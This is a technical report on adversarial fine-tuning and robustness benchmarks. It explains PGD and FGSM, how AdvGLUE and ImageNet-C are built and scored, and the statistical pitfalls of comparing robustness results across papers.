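# Adversarial fine-tuning measured on AdvGLUE and ImageNet-C: robustness gains and their cost in clean accuracy

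## Adversarial training, clean accuracy and two kinds of robustness

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm searches for a small change to the input that makes the model misclassify it, and the model then learns from the changed input with the correct label. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same method to a pretrained model. The practical question is whether learning to withstand altered inputs makes the model less accurate on ordinary ones.

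Two test sets of altered inputs, AdvGLUE for text and ImageNet-C for images, measure robustness. AdvGLUE is based on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled to test a single model on many kinds of text problem. One task is to tell whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. ImageNet-C is based on ImageNet, an object-recognition dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes.

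Researchers have tended to find that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on images but raises it on text. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network tested on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) puts the losses in computer vision at up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, but reports that its own version of adversarial training raised the GLUE score of BERT-base, a language model pretrained on general text, from 78.3 to 79.4.

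Neither pattern holds everywhere. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it raised BERT's score by 1.2 points on sentiment and 0.9 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered it by 3.4 points on a commonsense reasoning test.

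### Ordinary, adversarial and corrupted inputs

Clean accuracy is the share of the unaltered test set that a model labels correctly. Papers also call it standard, natural or benign accuracy. A trade-off is a gain in robustness that comes with a loss of clean accuracy relative to a matched baseline, which is a model that differs only in the adversarial part of its training.

An adversarial example is an input with a slight change, found by search, that makes a model get it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known image example, a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after the addition of a perturbation too faint to notice. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives a text example in which a review sentence says the force of a film seems to "bubble" up. When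 an attack misspells the word as "bybble", the model's prediction changes from positive to negative.

A common corruption is damage that arises independently of any model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from such damage, including fog, motion blur and low-light noise. AdvGLUE has no real equivalent of these corruptions. An algorithm chose which words to misspell because they strongly affected a model's prediction, although some of the misspellings look like everyday slips (a dropped letter, a neighbouring key).

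Hendrycks and Dietterich state the difference formally. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its label, both from a data distribution $D$, and let $c$ be a corruption from a set $C$. Then

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

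Corruption robustness is an average over kinds of damage. Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all perturbations $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$. (Read literally, the second formula uses a single $\delta$ for every image. Attacks in practice choose a fresh one for each input.)

A worst-case perturbation can shift a model's output much further than a random one of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this vulnerability with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. Suppose there are $n$ weights, all of size $m$. A perturbation that moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, so the average shift is zero and a typical shift is about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$ in size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the worst-case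 perturbation shifts the total nearly 400 times as far as an equally faint random one.

Their experiments on MNIST support this. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Networks trained on random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations did about as badly (86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the noise), while adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) also cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

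Robustness to every tiny change in an image doesn't guarantee robustness to common corruptions such as fog, either. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) note in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that these corruptions change an image much more than adversarial training usually allows.

A gain on AdvGLUE therefore means that a model better resists changes chosen because they break models, while a gain on ImageNet-C means that a model copes better, on average, with damage that wasn't designed to fool it. Wang, Xu and colleagues call AdvGLUE's setting "approximately worst-case" rather than a true worst case. The automatic attacks targeted surrogate models, versions of BERT and the related model RoBERTa, and every later model is tested on the same sentences rather than on attacks tailored to its own weaknesses.

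### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and most later papers use their form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label $y$ a lower probability. $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled examples from $D$. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the model fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to make the loss small even under that perturbation. Ordinary training is the special case where $S$ contains only $\delta=0$.

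For images, $S$ is usually a ball around the input,

$$S=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,\ \ x+\delta\in[0,1]^d\},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image and the second condition keeps each of them in its legal range. The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the largest change the set allows, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ fixes how to measure it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm only the largest single change counts. Under the $\ell_2$ norm the size of $\delta$ is its ordinary Euclidean length.

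Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon=4/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm lets every value change by up to 4. The same $\epsilon$ allows a much smaller change in the $\ell_2$ norm, where moving all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1. Readers comparing radii across papers therefore have to check the norm first.

### One step of PGD, and its short form FGSM

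Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss here. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball one step is

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_S\left[\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta^{t},y)\big)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction but discards the size, so every value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_S$ then returns any value that has left the allowed set to it.

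Take three pixel values on the 0–255 scale, a radius of $\epsilon=4/255$ and a step of $\alpha=2/255$, with invented gradients and a start at $\delta=0$:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 200 | 254 |
| Gradient there | +0.030 | −0.002 | +0.500 |
| After PGD step 1 | 102 | 198 | 255 (256 is out of range) |
| New gradient | +0.020 | +0.004 | +0.300 |
| After PGD step 2 | 104 | 200 | 255 |
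| New gradient | +0.010 | +0.006 | +0.200 |
| After PGD step 3 | 104 (106 exceeds ε) | 202 | 255 |
| FGSM, one step of size ε | 104 | 196 | 255 |

The last row is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is PGD with a single step of size $\alpha=\epsilon$. It computes the gradient only at the original image and uses it to step to the edge of the ball. This can fail, as pixel B shows. The loss at first rises as the pixel's value falls, but after a small move the direction reverses, and only multi-step PGD, which recomputes the gradient, can adjust.

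Once the search has produced $\delta$, training takes an ordinary gradient step on the parameters, but with the gradient computed at $x+\delta$. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. They admit that the theorem's conditions do not quite hold, since networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so they rely on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

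The number of steps affects both the compute required and the measurement of robustness. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, whereas FGSM only doubles the compute of ordinary training, according to Kireev and colleagues. FGSM works about as well as PGD when the radius is small. At larger radii, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM became robust to FGSM but had no resistance to PGD.

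The same caution applies to published robustness figures. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD at $\epsilon=8/255$, scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true worst-case accuracy, because an attack may miss the most harmful perturbation.

### Why text methods perturb embeddings

None of this carries over directly to words. A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a word cannot be changed slightly. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, instead perturbed the embeddings, the vectors of decimal numbers into which the model first converts words. Zhu and colleagues give another reason to perturb embeddings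 rather than words. Swapping words can change what a sentence means, and without human checking it is unclear whether the old label still applies.

Zhu and colleagues write the embedded sentence as a matrix $X$ and feed the model $X+\delta$, limiting the Frobenius norm of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to $\epsilon$. Their PGD step divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm instead of taking the sign of each entry. With a gradient of (3, 4) and a step size of $\alpha=0.1$, their step moves the two values by 0.06 and 0.08, while a sign step would move both by 0.1.

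Zhu and colleagues call their adversary, which perturbs embeddings, "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can reach vectors that no word occupies. That claim seems too strong when the radius $\epsilon$ is small, since replacing a word can move its embedding much farther than $\epsilon$. An attack that appends a distracting web address also adds new tokens, which no $\delta$ of fixed shape can represent. Miyato and colleagues claimed less. Because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, they offered the method only as regularisation to help a classifier generalise, and explicitly not as a defence. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether it also helps on AdvGLUE.

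Radii in embedding space are also hard to compare across papers. A model can shrink the effect of any fixed perturbation by making its embeddings larger. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues did not. Miyato and colleagues plotted results at $\epsilon=5$, while Wu and colleagues fixed $\epsilon=0.1$.

How researchers choose the radius $\epsilon$ matters more for the loss of clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues used $\epsilon$ to specify the attacks a network should withstand, and accepted whatever clean accuracy resulted. Miyato and colleagues tuned it on held-out data for the best performance on ordinary text. This choice alone may explain some of the contrast between images and text.

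### Where training starts, and what goes into each batch

Mądry and colleagues trained networks from random parameters, using only adversarial images. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, instead adversarially trained existing image classifiers for a short time. They did this partly to save computation, since they estimate that PGD training takes 8 to 10 times as much as ordinary training. They had also noticed that robustness on test images peaks early in a long adversarial run, then declines as the network overfits. They report better clean accuracy and robustness than competing methods, but those methods also used adversarial training, so the result does not show that fine-tuning preserved the original network's clean accuracy.

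In text, fine-tuning usually starts from a model that hasn't been trained on the task. BERT, for example, is pretrained on general text, so adversarial fine-tuning trains it for the task and for robustness at the same time. The matched baseline is the same pretrained model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. For an image classifier already trained on its classes, the natural baseline is the network before adversarial fine-tuning, ideally with an equal amount of extra ordinary training.

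The other choice is whether the model still sees clean inputs. A mixed objective keeps both:

$$\lambda\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to one half and did not try other values because it worked well enough. Wu and colleagues also used one half. With $\lambda=0$ the model trains only on adversarial inputs, and the objective does not directly reward correct predictions on unaltered ones. This may lower clean accuracy, though the effect also depends on the radius, because at a very small $\epsilon$ an adversarial image is almost a clean one. Kireev and colleagues compared shrinking the radius with mixing in clean examples on images and found that the two gave similar results overall.

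## What AdvGLUE measures

Wang and colleagues gave AdvGLUE the same training data and scoring rules as GLUE, so researchers can fine-tune a model once on ordinary GLUE text and test it on both benchmarks. This gives a clean score and a robustness score for the same model.

AdvGLUE covers five of GLUE's nine tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In RTE and MNLI, it reads two passages and decides whether the second follows from the first. The only answers in RTE are yes and no, while MNLI splits "no" into contradiction and neutral. MNLI also has two test sets, a "matched" one from the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one from other genres. Wang and colleagues left out WNLI, which had too little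 data, and tasks with no well-defined automatic attack, such as CoLA, which tests grammatical acceptability.

### Fourteen sources of difficult text

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE from GLUE's development sets, the labelled examples researchers use to check a model while developing it. They took all 872 sentences for SST-2 and all 277 pairs for RTE, and sampled 1,000 cases for each of the larger tasks. They then applied ten automatic methods to these and added human-written examples from four existing sources.

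Five of the automatic methods work on single words. TextBugger introduces typos, such as a space inside a word or a digit in place of a similar-looking letter. TextFooler substitutes near-synonyms, BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to propose words that fit the context, and SememePSO takes substitutes from a dictionary-like knowledge base. CompAttack combines these approaches. In one QNLI example, the question asks for the population of the Dutch Republic before a wave of emigration. The sentence breaks off just before the number, so the correct label is that it doesn't contain the answer. After TextBugger splits "huge" into "hu ge", the models under attack predict that the sentence does contain the answer.

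Five more methods alter whole sentences. Three rewrite the syntax, and two add a distraction, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". Adding a web address after the Dutch Republic question causes the same mistake as the typo.

The human-written examples come from templates and from crowdworkers who had tried to fool earlier models. To label them correctly, a model has to handle things like negation, numbers and the order of events. One reads "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying", which the models labelled negative. These examples make up 747 of the 4,978 test items, or 15%. Many have no unaltered original, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, and a model that fails them may simply be bad at the reasoning involved.

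### The filters

The three surrogate models, all fine-tuned on GLUE, were a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The output of most attacks then passed through several filters.

The transfer filter kept an example made against one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two. The next filter limited how much the text could differ from the original. It discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed, and for each sentence-level attack it kept the examples with the highest BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

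Crowdworkers checked the remaining examples. To qualify, they had to label at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples correctly. Of the 100 people who tried each task, between 33 (MNLI) and 70 (SST-2) passed. Five workers labelled each example, and Wang and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

Two success rates show how much the filters removed. If $f$ is a surrogate model, $A$ an attack, and $x$ an original sentence with label $y$, the attack success rate is

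$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{x:\ f(x)=y\ \text{and}\ f(A(x))\neq y\}}{\#\{x:\ f(x)=y\}},$$

the share of correctly classified sentences that the attack turns into mistakes. The curated rate counts only the mistakes whose altered text survives every filter. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate was 95.4% before filtering and 9.0% after it. No attack on any task kept a curated rate of 11% or more.

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled human readers, but their breakdown of the filters supports a weaker claim. For word-level attacks on SST-2, the filters together removed 89.6% of the examples, but the transfer filter alone removed 61.5% and the limit on changed words another 16.0%. Both filters may remove valid examples, such as one that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, or one that changes a fifth of the words. Annotators removed 12.0%, a little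 over half of the examples that reached them. On the other four tasks, they rejected between 58% and 71% of the word-level examples they saw. These rejection rates are still high, and they mean that robustness figures from unfiltered text attacks include many sentences whose labels are wrong or unclear.

Wang and colleagues also estimated human accuracy on the surviving items by comparing one randomly chosen annotator's label with the majority label. This gave 87% on SST-2, 89% on MNLI, 92% on RTE, 85% on QNLI and 89% on QQP. These figures are less informative than they seem, because every surviving item has at least four matching labels out of five, which guarantees average agreement of at least 80%. Nobody tested a new group of people on the finished items. The nearest comparison is with ordinary GLUE text, where individual qualified workers scored between 80.4% (MNLI) and 89.2% (SST-2)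 against the official labels.

People can agree on a sentence's label even when the sentence is unnatural. One AdvGLUE question is about people you have never met who have "infected" your life the most, where the original word was "influenced".

Wang and colleagues did not apply this curation to the distraction examples or the human-written ones, which they considered valid by definition or already checked by crowdworkers. By the counts in their table of attack types, these examples make up 1,760 test items, about 35% of the total.

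### Scores in 2021

Wang and colleagues tested six pretrained language models that had been fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The BERT and RoBERTa models they tested were trained from different random seeds than the surrogates. The GLUE column below gives the average score on the same five tasks, measured on GLUE's development sets. The last column, calculated for this report from the published task scores, uses a different averaging method.

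| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE, average of five tasks | AdvGLUE, average of six accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | 85.76 | 33.68 | 34.49 |
| ELECTRA (Large) | 93.16 | 41.69 | 39.23 |
| RoBERTa (Large) | 91.44 | 50.21 | 50.65 |
| T5 (Large) | 90.39 | 56.82 | 55.25 |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 91.87 | 59.22 | 59.35 |
| DeBERTa (Large) | 92.67 | 60.86 | 60.99 |

These models are now mainly of historical interest, but most experiments on adversarial fine-tuning in text still use them as baselines. Their scores vary far more on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. ELECTRA had the best clean GLUE score of the six but the second-worst AdvGLUE score, so a high GLUE score was a poor guide to robustness.

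BERT did worse than random guessing on every task. A program that ignored the text and always gave each task's most common label would average about 50 under the five-task rule, roughly level with RoBERTa and well above BERT and ELECTRA. On QQP it would be right 70.4% of the time, because 297 of the 422 test pairs are not duplicates, and none of the six models reached that accuracy. A score below 50 on AdvGLUE reflects how Wang and colleagues chose the items and doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing.

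The average also doesn't show how much accuracy varies between kinds of alteration. DeBERTa was right on 74.9% of the typo examples but only 22.8% of those from ANLI, a set that crowdworkers wrote in several rounds to fool progressively stronger models. Typos also count heavily in the average. Wang and colleagues wanted each attack to contribute a similar number of items, but TextBugger's typo examples passed the filters unusually often and make up 933 of the test items, compared with 324 from BERT-ATTACK. A training method that mostly helps with misspellings can therefore raise the overall score noticeably.

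### Two ways of averaging

The official AdvGLUE average gives the five tasks equal weight. It first averages the matched and mismatched MNLI accuracies into one number, and does the same with QQP's accuracy and F1. F1 combines two shares: how many of the pairs that a model marks as duplicates really are duplicates, and how many of the real duplicates it finds. A program that never marks a duplicate gets an F1 of zero, so including F1 penalises the constant answer that does so well on accuracy. Writing each task's accuracy as its name, with $m$ and $mm$ for the two MNLI sets,

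$$A_5=\frac{1}{5}\left[\text{SST2}+\text{QNLI}+\text{RTE}+\frac{\text{MNLI}_m+\text{MNLI}_{mm}}{2}+\frac{\text{QQP}+\text{QQP}_{F1}}{2}\right].$$

Other papers drop F1 and average six accuracies:

$$A_6=\frac{1}{6}\left[\text{SST2}+\text{QNLI}+\text{RTE}+\text{MNLI}_m+\text{MNLI}_{mm}+\text{QQP}\right].$$

This counts MNLI twice. Doing so changes the average by less than a point for most of the 2021 models, but it lowers the average for ELECTRA, which did very badly on MNLI, by 2.5 points.

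Some published tables mix the two averaging rules. *IM-BERT* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025), which tests a version of BERT with altered connections between its layers, lists a test average of 34.49 for BERT (Large), calculated from six accuracies. The same table includes averages for adversarially trained models, copied from the AdvGLUE paper, that follow the five-task rule.

Wu and colleagues average six accuracies on the development set, but their test averages match a mean of seven columns, with QQP's F1 as a separate column. This gives DeBERTa an average of 59.1 instead of 60.86 from the same task scores. The difference of 1.8 points is nearly as large as the 2.0-point gain they report for their training method. Comparing averages across papers is safe only after recalculating them from the task scores.

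### Fixed attacks and selected items

AdvGLUE's sentences are fixed, so a model can score well on them and still fail when someone runs TextFooler directly against it. A high score is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker. This matters especially for large language models, because the original texts targeted models like BERT. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, therefore supplemented AdvGLUE with newly generated attacks, later known as AdvGLUE++.

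The way Wang and colleagues selected items lowers scores. The transfer filter kept only attacks that had worked on all three surrogates, so the surrogates would score zero on the part of the benchmark that passed through it. Accuracy under attack, as Mądry and colleagues measured it on images, counts every test image, including those on which the attack fails, whereas AdvGLUE's filter removes failed attacks.

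TextFooler's items in SST-2 come from about 9% of the reviews that the surrogates had classified correctly. A new model that failed on all of these reviews but no others would lose only about 9 points of accuracy under that attack, yet it would score zero on the corresponding AdvGLUE items. RoBERTa's 41-point drop, from 91.44 to 50.21, is therefore not an estimate of how much accuracy it would lose if these attacks were applied to typical sentences. An AdvGLUE score is useful for ranking models on the same difficult items, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on a model's accuracy under attack.

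Even the ranking may be unfair to models related to the surrogates. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that using a model to select test items made the test harder for all 18 pretrained models studied. A smaller set of experiments, on items that people had written to fool a model, showed signs that these items were disproportionately hard for that model. The paper recommends against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to build it.

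Wang and colleagues discuss this concern, including whether a model could rank higher on the leaderboard merely by making different mistakes from the surrogates. They argue that the items must exploit weaknesses many models share, because ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa even though only RoBERTa is a surrogate. The items clearly transfer to other models to some degree, but the task scores make this argument less convincing. ELECTRA did slightly better than RoBERTa on SST-2 and QQP and 5 points better on QNLI. Its average is lower because it fell behind on the other two tasks, MNLI (14.6% and 20.2% on the two sets) and RTE (23.0%).

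If an adversarially fine-tuned RoBERTa beats an ordinary RoBERTa on AdvGLUE, it may have become harder to fool, or it may have become different enough from AdvGLUE's surrogate models that it no longer shares their particular mistakes. A matched baseline can't separate the two explanations, because the baseline is the model that most resembles the surrogates. Testing both models against new attacks would help.

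### Sampling error

Several of the tasks have few test items. If a model's true accuracy on a kind of item is $p$, its score on $n$ independent items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy, this is 2.9 percentage points for the 304 test items of RTE, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 44% to 56%. The public development set is much smaller, with 738 items in all. The sizes below come from the paper and Wang and colleagues' public dataset page, which agree.

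| Task | Test items | Standard error at 50% | Development items | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,420 | 1.3 | 148 | 4.1 |
| QQP | 422 | 2.4 | 78 | 5.7 |
| QNLI | 968 | 1.6 | 148 | 4.1 |
| RTE | 304 | 2.9 | 81 | 5.6 |
| MNLI, both sets | 1,864 | 1.2 | 283 | 3.0 |

The 283 MNLI items comprise 121 matched and 162 mismatched ones. When papers report the two sets separately, the standard errors are 4.5 and 3.9 points. Averaging over tasks reduces the error to about 0.9 points for the whole test set and 1.9 for the six accuracies of the development set. On a single development task, a few items can change the score noticeably. RTE has 81 items, so four more correct answers raise accuracy by about 5 points.

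These figures are probably too low because the items aren't independent. RTE's 304 test items come from about 250 original pairs (90% of 277), so some must be different alterations of the same pair. A model that misunderstands the original pair will tend to get every alteration of it wrong.

Comparing two models on the same items reduces the noise somewhat, because only items that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in scores. If these make up a share $d$ of the $n$ items and the two scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d=20\%$, this gives 2.6 points on the RTE test set and 5.0 on the development set. An improvement of 2 or 3 points on RTE alone is within the noise on either set.

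Differences in training add to this. On the mismatched MNLI development set, Wu and colleagues report 19.3% for an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT, averaged over five runs, while Kim and colleagues report 27.8%. Both groups tested on the same 162 items, so the gap presumably comes from details of the fine-tuning. It is larger than the gains reported for many robustness methods, which makes a baseline copied from another paper a poor substitute for one trained alongside the new method.

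Researchers used the development set heavily because the test set was hidden for more than two years, and they had to upload a model to get an official score. The AdvGLUE website released the annotated test set on 25 January 2024, together with the unaltered GLUE development examples. Small samples are still in use. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform for large language models, includes 576 AdvGLUE prompts, the same number as the development set without mismatched MNLI. Overall accuracy on that many items has a standard error of about 2 points. The release also makes results for newer models harder to trust, since their training data may include the test items.

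## What ImageNet-C measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied their corruptions to all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the labelled photographs on which researchers usually measure clean accuracy. They kept every result, whereas AdvGLUE contains only items that passed a filter. An ImageNet-C score therefore fairly estimates how often a model would correctly classify ordinary photographs with this kind of damage.

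Sampling error is much smaller on ImageNet-C than on AdvGLUE. At 50% accuracy, 50,000 images give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The choice of corruptions adds more uncertainty, because there are only 15 and models might rank differently on another set.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The corruptions fall into four groups, each with one extra corruption that researchers can use for tuning. The table lists AlexNet's error rates, averaged over severities. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, is the benchmark's reference model.

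| Group | Test corruptions (AlexNet's error, %) | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (88.6), shot (89.4), impulse (92.3) | Speckle noise (84.5) |
| Blur | Defocus (82.0), frosted glass (82.6), motion (78.6), zoom (79.8) | Gaussian blur (78.7) |
| Weather | Snow (86.7), frost (82.7), fog (81.9), brightness (56.5) | Spatter (71.8) |
| Digital | Contrast (85.3), elastic (64.6), pixelation (71.8), JPEG (60.7) | Saturation (65.8) |

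Most of these corruptions imitate the effects of a physical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object, and frost occurs when ice crystals form on a lens. Elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Spatter, one of the extra corruptions, imitates rain or mud on the lens.

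Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, giving 75 corrupted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in all. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption between images, so the fog pattern, for example, is different in each photograph.

The corruptions range from hard to notice to severe enough that they can make the image unrecognizable. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering image models' internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich report no human accuracy on these images, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error even a perfect classifier could remove.

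### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides the classifier's total over the five severities by AlexNet's:

$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}^f_c.$$

Papers usually multiply both by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

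$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

The relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 corruptions.

On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has a published corruption error of 80, meaning its average error is 80% of AlexNet's. AlexNet's average error is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's is about 70.9%. On clean images, ResNet-50 gets 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%. The noise therefore adds 47.0 points to ResNet-50's error and 45.1 to AlexNet's, which gives a relative corruption error of 104 (100 × 47.0/45.1).

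Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 is much more robust than AlexNet by mCE (76.7 against 100) but slightly less robust by relative mCE (105.0 against 100). Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed" between the two networks, and that ResNet-50 does better on damaged images mainly because it does better on all images. That conclusion depends on counting losses in percentage points, which favors AlexNet because it has less accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet keeps only a fifth of its clean accuracy (11.4 out of 56.5 points), while ResNet-50 keeps 38%.

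The relative measure is particularly risky for judging adversarial training, because a model can score better by getting worse on clean images. Suppose a training method raised ResNet-50's clean error from 23.9% to 33.9% and left its error under Gaussian noise at 70.9%. Its relative corruption error would still improve from 104 to 82.

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but its average error on corrupted images is 60.8%. mCE and average accuracy can also rank models differently, because dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to corruptions where AlexNet made fewer errors. For example, if two models start from the same baseline, and model A gains 10 points of accuracy on impulse noise while model B gains 8 points on brightness, model A has the higher average accuracy but model B has the better mCE.

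| | Gain in average accuracy | Reduction in mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10/15 = 0.67 | (10/0.923)/15 = 0.72 |
| Model B | 8/15 = 0.53 | (8/0.565)/15 = 0.94 |

Model A has the higher average accuracy, but model B has the lower mCE. In practice the discrepancy is usually small. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) lists two versions of ResNet-50 that both reach 52.6% average accuracy, with mCEs of 60.7 and 60.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE would equal average error.

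### The rule against training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a model handles types of image corruption it has not seen before. A model trained on fog will do better on fog, but that is little evidence that it will do better on snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough for a model to handle other types.

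The first version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, ruled out training on any of the 75 test corruptions. The final version only discourages it and asks researchers to state whether they did it. Both versions leave other training data open, and the final one explicitly permits other distortions, such as uniform noise, and standard augmentation. (Augmentation means altering training images at random, for example by cropping or mirroring them, so that the model sees more variety.)

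A distortion permitted in training can closely resemble a forbidden one. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the three noise corruptions, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. These figures imply that accuracy on the noise corruptions alone rose from about 27% to 59%, so they accounted for more than 60% of the gain despite being a fifth of the benchmark.

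Rusak and colleagues put scores in brackets wherever a test corruption had appeared in training, and reported results without the noise group as well. They also trained a model on speckle noise, one of the four extra corruptions, and it reached 46.4%, ahead of almost all earlier methods. The 2018 rules explicitly allowed training on the extras, but speckle noise looks so much like Gaussian noise that allowing it nearly defeats the rule against training on test corruptions.

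Other overlaps between training edits and test corruptions are easier to miss. AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of an image, leaves out edits such as contrast and brightness because they are in the test set. Rusak and colleagues point out that one remaining edit, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks much like the test set's JPEG damage. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen edits, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. They learned only afterwards that the edits included brightness and contrast, and warned readers not to compare their scores with those in other papers.

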